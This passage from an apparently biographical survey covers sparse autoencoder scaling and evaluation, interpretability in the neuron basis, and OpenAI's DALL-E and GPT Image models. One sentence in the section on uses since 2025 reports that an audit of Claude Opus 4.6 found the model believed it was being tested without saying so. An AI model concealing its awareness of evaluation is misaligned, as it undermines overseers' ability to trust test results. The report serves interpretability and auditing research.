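L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average vector. At k = 32, each doubling of n cuts the first term by about 11 per cent, but the second stays at about 0.20 however large n becomes. The team had not expected such a floor, because a large enough autoencoder can reproduce any vector. They suspect that part of the activations is unstructured noise. With random numbers in place of activations, the error fell only as n to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

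The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Only 7 per cent of its latents were dead at the end, though the team lacked the computing power to train it to convergence.

### Measuring the quality of latents

An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error even if its latents are meaningless. With unlimited latents and k = 1, for example, it could give every vector its own latent and reconstruct everything without finding any structure. Gao and colleagues therefore used several other measures.

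One test was to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicted text. With the 16-million-latent autoencoder in place, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its computing power. On a more common scale, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero, the same autoencoder scores 98.2 per cent. That score overstates how well the reconstruction works, because zeroing the activations does so much damage. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made the same criticism of the field and added that studying circuits would require autoencoders in several layers at once, which could make the losses worse. Leo Gao largely agreed in a reply, but argued that how well people can explain the latents also matters.

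The team tested whether the autoencoders find features that people expect by collecting 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a language, and looking for the single latent that best predicted each answer. Latents did much better than single entries of the residual stream, and TopK generally did better than the older design. On GPT-4, the scores improved as the autoencoder trained, although its training didn't use the tasks. The measure is noisy, and its validity depends on the chosen features being natural ones for a language model.

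Explanations are harder to score. A latent that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" may be labeled "stop", which covers all its activations but also predicts many that don't occur. The team generated explanations with Neuron to Graph, which automatically describes a latent as a set of short token patterns with gaps, and checked them for missed activations and false alarms. Explanations of TopK latents matched more than 1.5 times as many real activations as explanations of latents from the older design, with only slightly more false alarms. When the team rebuilt GPT-2 small's activations from these explanations alone, the model predicted text better than is possible from word-pair statistics alone. However, the patterns can describe only simple latents.

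The last measure was how narrowly each latent affects the output. The team removed one latent at a time from GPT-2 small and recorded the changes v in the scores of all possible tokens at the same position and later ones, 16 positions in all. With N changes in total, (‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂)²/N is 1 if every score changes equally and 1/N if only one changes. The value was 10 to 14 per cent for latents and about 60 per cent for single entries of the residual stream.

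More latents generally improved all these measures. Making more of them active at once narrowed their effects but made them harder to explain. This pattern no longer held with 512 active latents (k = 512), which is close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's vectors. The latents can also control behaviour. For example, forcing a profanity latent to negative values made GPT-2 swear much less.

Gao and colleagues left several problems open. Many latents, especially in GPT-4, still responded to a mixture of things when the team looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones. TopK gives every token exactly k latents, although some tokens probably need more than others. The training passages were only 64 tokens long, which may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Nobody knew which measure best predicts practical usefulness.

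According to the contribution notes, Goh suggested using TopK and contributed intuitions about TopK, AuxK and optimization. Gao ran most of the experiments on architecture and scaling. The team cites Goh's 2016 post among earlier work on finding features.

### Uses and doubts since 2025

Sparse methods have some practical uses. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported in October 2025 that it had built detectors for personal information with sparse autoencoders and deployed them at the Japanese company Rakuten. The older algorithm, k-SVD, is also in use again. *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding* (2025) applies a faster version of it to image models.

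Two leading teams have nevertheless moved away from taking networks apart as a goal in itself. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which had published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on AI safety (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. One of Anthropic's newer tools does not use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an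 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed that it was being tested but did not say so.

### Are neurons already sparse enough?

Other researchers doubt that language models need a separately learned dictionary. Each neuron in a model's MLP blocks multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The sum over a block's neurons has the same form as Goh's Da, with a dictionary learned during the model's own training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as the latents of sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits through them directly.

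In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goh's former colleague Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent more have two related jobs. A 2023 OpenAI project, whose authors included Cammarata and Goh, had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. The new figure also depends on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

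The essay also revises a conclusion from *Zoom In*, which Goh co-wrote. In InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons, and the team took this as superposition. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. Cammarata proposes instead that neurons grow outwards from one meaning to related ones, and traces this idea to a subsection of the multimodal neurons article. For instance, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". When Cammarata improved InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

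Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

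Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about the Bible. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

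The results do not contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who split up the residual stream. Its individual entries are not neurons, and they performed poorly. But the results do weaken the case for training a dictionary before studying a model's neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

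A small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss is allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is clear, explaining one prediction in a large model may therefore involve a very large number of them. inneratom-ai did not test the 90 per cent estimate, but plans to check it by labelling neurons independently.

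## Generating images from text

In January 2021, OpenAI announced DALL-E, a model that generates images from captions. In the same month it announced CLIP, which can score how well an image fits a caption but cannot generate images. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) lists Goh as one of its four primary authors, with Aditya Ramesh, Mikhail Pavlov and Scott Gray, but does not describe their individual contributions. Goh has worked on image generators at intervals since then, and the 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders came between two of them.

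### The first DALL-E

DALL-E is an autoregressive model, so it generates its output piece by piece, with each piece conditioned on the earlier ones. Language models generate text this way, one token at a time. To do the same with pictures, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues first needed a vocabulary of picture tokens (*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, 2021).

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values. Processing them as a sequence would take far too much memory, and a model trained to predict them would use much of its capacity on fine texture instead of the larger shapes that make objects recognizable. The team therefore trained a discrete variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens and rebuilds the image from the grid. Each token has 8,192 possible values. The grid has only 1,024 tokens, 192 times fewer than the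 number of brightness values, but the compression may lose details such as a cat's fur or the writing on a shopfront.

Picking one token out of 8,192 is a jump, so it has no useful gradient. Goh had faced the same obstacle in the work on dataset constraints, where a ramp replaced each jump. Here the encoder gives every possible token i a score lᵢ, and during training the decoder receives a mixture of all the tokens, in which token i has the weight

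exp((lᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((lⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where gᵢ is random noise and τ is a number called the temperature. The team lowered τ gradually from 1 to 1/16. If the noisy scores of two tokens differ by 1, the mixture contains them in a ratio of 2.7 to 1 at the start and nearly nine million to 1 at the end, by which time it is almost a single choice.

In the second stage, the team placed the tokens of each caption, padded to 256, in front of the 1,024 image tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3, to predict every token from the ones before it. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of these predictions:

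p(t₁, …, t₁₂₈₀) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(t₁₂₈₀ | t₁, …, t₁₂₇₉)

The loss averages the negative logarithm of the predicted probabilities separately for text and image tokens. The image average has a weight of 7/8 and the text average 1/8, because the images mattered more. The transformer had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 250 million image-text pairs from the internet.

Ramesh and colleagues found numerical precision the hardest part of the project. They stored most numbers in 16 bits to save memory, but in a model of this size some gradients were so small that they rounded to zero. They solved this by scaling the gradients separately in each block of the network. They also compressed the gradients that machines sent to each other into approximations about 85 per cent smaller. Goh's thesis similarly uses less exact gradients to save a lot of work, but the credits do not show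 whether Goh helped with the compression.

To generate a picture, the program gives the transformer a caption and receives a probability for each possible first image token. It draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the grid is full. The decoder then turns the grid into pixels. Because the draws are random, one caption can produce many different pictures, some much better than others. The team usually generated 512 and used CLIP to pick the ones that best matched the caption, though the benefit of generating more began to level off after 32.

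The main test used captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Groups of five people compared DALL-E's pictures with those of DF-GAN, an earlier model trained on that collection. The majority found DALL-E's picture more realistic in 90 per cent of cases and closer to the caption in 93 per cent. These figures measure the generator and CLIP together, because CLIP chose each DALL-E picture from 512 candidates.

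DALL-E's training data included about 21 per cent of the MS-COCO test images, without their captions. Excluding those images did not significantly change the automatically measured scores. On a specialized collection of bird photographs, DALL-E did much worse than the best earlier model. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a general model was less likely to do well on such narrow material without further training.

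DALL-E could also do some tasks it wasn't trained for. Given the top half of an image, showing a cat, and a caption asking for the same cat as a sketch below, it could sometimes draw a similar cat. It was less reliable when a caption described several things. Asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put both animals in sweaters or drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog.

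These are failures of attribute binding, the task of attaching each property to the right object. OpenAI reported that the success rate fell sharply as the number of objects rose. Rewording a caption without changing its meaning could also turn a success into a failure.

### Better captions for DALL-E 3

DALL-E 2, which followed in 2022, is a diffusion model. To train such a model, researchers mix each image x₀ with random noise ε,

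x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where a lies between 0 and 1, and train a network to estimate the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, so the whole picture takes shape at once instead of token by token. Two of the system's developers, Alex Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal, were already working on diffusion when OpenAI published the first DALL-E, according to VentureBeat's *Two years after DALL-E debut, its inventor is surprised by impact*.

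Goh probably had no significant part in DALL-E 2. Goh is not named in the credits or thanks in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, or in the acknowledgements of the research paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). Evaluators preferred DALL-E 2's pictures to the first DALL-E's 88.8 per cent of the time for photorealism and 71.7 per cent of the time for matching the caption.

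Goh's next project, DALL-E 3, focused on making images match their captions. OpenAI released it in 2023. OpenAI's *About DALL·E 3* lists Goh, James Betker, Li Jing and Ramesh under "core research and execution". The accompanying paper, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, marks the same four as equal contributors.

The paper attributes much of the trouble to the training data. People who caption images on the web usually name the main subject and leave out the background, the number and position of objects, their colours, and any writing in the picture. Some captions have almost nothing to do with the image. A photograph of a bathtub, for instance, came with text that only pointed to a plumbing company's website. Training on such pairs does little to teach a model to connect every word of a prompt with something in the picture.

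Betker and colleagues therefore built a captioner, a language model that also receives CLIP's vector F(i) for an image i. Its training maximizes

Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | preceding tokens, F(i))

which is the usual objective of a language model with the image added as a condition. At first the captioner left out the same details as its training captions did. The team then trained it further on a small set of captions that describe only the main subject, and made a second version with long captions that also cover surroundings, style, colours and visible text. They used both versions to write new captions for every image in the dataset.

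To measure the effect, they trained three identical diffusion models on the same images. One was trained with the original captions, another with 95 per cent short synthetic captions, and the third with 95 per cent long synthetic captions. Each model then generated 50,000 images, and the team used CLIP to score how well these matched their captions. On the original human captions, both models trained with synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the first model. The difference was much larger on long synthetic captions. The smaller gain is a better guide to results on people's own prompts, because the long test captions came from the same captioner that had supplied the training text.

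The remaining 5 per cent of captions were written by humans, to counteract an image model's tendency to pick up accidental regularities in its training text, such as captions that always begin with "a". A model that has learned such a pattern may do badly on prompts that break it. The team also tried smaller shares of synthetic captions. They stopped the run with 65 per cent halfway through because it was far behind. Among 80, 90 and 95 per cent, the higher share always gave a higher score.

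An image model trained on long descriptions works best with long prompts, but users tend to type short ones. Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand each prompt before it reached the model. This adds missing details and can clear up a confusing request. For "a bird scaring a scarecrow", GPT-4 described a large bird swooping down on a scarecrow that seems to tremble with fear.

DALL-E 3 is a larger model trained on the 95 per cent mixture. The table shows the share of images that GPT-V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, judged correct on Drawbench, a set of difficult prompts. It also gives scores from another benchmark, T2I-CompBench, for three kinds of binding.

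| Test | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawbench, original prompts | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| Drawbench, expanded prompts | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Colour binding | 81.1% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Shape binding | 67.5% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Texture binding | 80.7% | 63.7% | 55.2% |

Captions alone do not account for these differences. The team says in a footnote that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements over DALL-E 2, which they lacked the time and computing power to test separately. GPT-V, the judge, did no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, including those that involved counting objects, so the team also asked people to compare the pictures. On 170 prompts typical of real use, DALL-E 3's Elo rating for following the prompt was 258 points higher than that of Midjourney 5.2, a rival generator. On the usual Elo scale, this corresponds to winning about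 82 per cent of direct comparisons.

Some of the captioner's faults reappeared in DALL-E 3. The captioner was unreliable about where objects were, and DALL-E 3 did not reliably follow phrases such as "to the left of". The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 often failed to draw the species named in a prompt. DALL-E 3 also misspelled words in its pictures, with missing or extra letters. The team suspected that this happened because the network that encodes the prompt receives whole words as single tokens, so the image model has to infer their spelling.

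### Binding and lettering in GPT-4o

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's standard image generator with one built into GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT already used. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) names Goh as the image generation leader and as one of six people under "foundational research". Goh also appeared in the launch video with Sam Altman and four others, according to *4o Image Generation in ChatGPT and Sora* (Kim, 2025).

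Goh told The Verge that the model was "a step change above previous models", a remark Futurism also quoted. Robison's article for The Verge, *OpenAI rolls out image generation powered by GPT-4o to ChatGPT*, gives Goh's account of two improvements.

One improvement was in binding, the ability to match each object with its requested attributes. A model that binds poorly may respond to a request for a blue star and a red triangle with a red star and no triangle. Goh said that most image models start to mix up colours and shapes at around five to eight objects, whereas the new model could handle 15 to 20. OpenAI gives a more cautious range of 10 to 20. Its example is a grid of 16 items, including a blue star, a red triangle and an orange cat in a black baseball cap. OpenAI labels the picture as the best of five attempts, so it shows that the model can bind 16 objects but not how often it does.

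The other improvement was in lettering. One misspelled title can make a poster unusable, so occasional errors matter more in lettering than in a landscape. Goh said the text had become consistently usable through "many months of small improvements" rather than a single breakthrough. Very small text still caused mistakes.

Robison reports that the system is autoregressive and generates images from left to right and top to bottom, whereas DALL-E 3 and most other generators of the time used diffusion. Goh speculated that this difference might explain the better binding and lettering. The idea is plausible because an autoregressive model can take the finished part of a picture into account when it generates the next part. If it has already drawn a red triangle, for example, it may be less likely to confuse the triangle's color or shape with those of other objects.

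The earlier models are a reason for caution about crediting autoregression, though. The first DALL-E was autoregressive and often confused the colours of objects, while DALL-E 3 bound colours much better than DALL-E 2 even though both used diffusion. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o differently from DALL-E 3, using images and text jointly and then applying what it calls "aggressive post-training". To isolate the effect of autoregression, researchers would have to train two otherwise similar models that generate images in different ways. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Robison's article mentions such a comparison.

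One sample of the model's output in the announcement shows a whiteboard diagram in which a transformer produces tokens and a diffusion model turns them into pixels. The words on the board come from the prompt. They may hint at how the system works, but they do not establish its design.

The new generator was slower than its predecessor and could take up to a minute per image. Jackie Shannon, the product lead, told Robison that the quality made up for the wait.

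### The GPT Image models

OpenAI made the same technology available to outside developers in April 2025 as gpt-image-1, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. GPT Image 1.5, with Goh as research lead, followed in December. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI releases new image model* that there was concern at the time that OpenAI was falling behind its rivals.

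According to OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), the new model generated images up to four times faster, handled smaller and denser text, and changed only what the user asked for when editing a photograph. To show how well it followed instructions, OpenAI asked the old and new models for the same six-by-six grid of items. Only a few of the items have a colour or other property that a model could give to the wrong object, so the example tests whether the model places each item correctly more than it tests binding.

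OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) describes it as the company's first image model with "thinking capabilities". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026), the model can search the web and plan a layout before generating an image, and it can produce a consistent set of images instead of a single one.

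Goh's role in this model is uncertain. The promotional post *GPT Image 2 Team Revealed* calls Goh the team lead, while press reports give the title of research lead to Boyuan Chen, who was on the core team for GPT Image 1.5. The two titles could describe different jobs, but the post is weak evidence. Press reports also quote Chen as saying that OpenAI had redesigned the architecture from scratch. If that is right, Goh's guess about GPT-4o may not apply to the newer models.

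Images 2.5 appeared in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promises up to 50 per cent less waiting than with 2.0, more reliable editing over several rounds, and a feature that turns rough sketches into finished pictures. It lists only "OpenAI" as the author, so it does not document any individual's role. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced that the tool was faster again and could make short animations. It is unclear whether Goh worked on this version. By November, people were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, up from just over 3 billion in September.

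The main dispute over these products is about copying artists' work and people's faces. Platformer's *How to see the future using DALL-E 3*, for which Goh briefed the reporter, describes as unresolved what the makers of image generators owe the artists whose work they train on. Getty Images had already sued over the use of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. OpenAI designed DALL-E 3 to decline requests for the style of a living artist or for a public figure by name, and let creators exclude their images from the training of future models, but not existing ones. In 2025 it relaxed the rule on public figures. Under the policy Willison quotes in *Introducing 4o image generation*, those who do not want the model to depict them can opt out. OpenAI continued to block sexual deepfakes, kept tighter limits on pictures of real people, and attached metadata to each image identifying its origin.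 By Images 2.5 it was also using an invisible watermark. According to DataNorth's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5*, OpenAI warns in its safety document that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could make fake images of real people and events more convincing.
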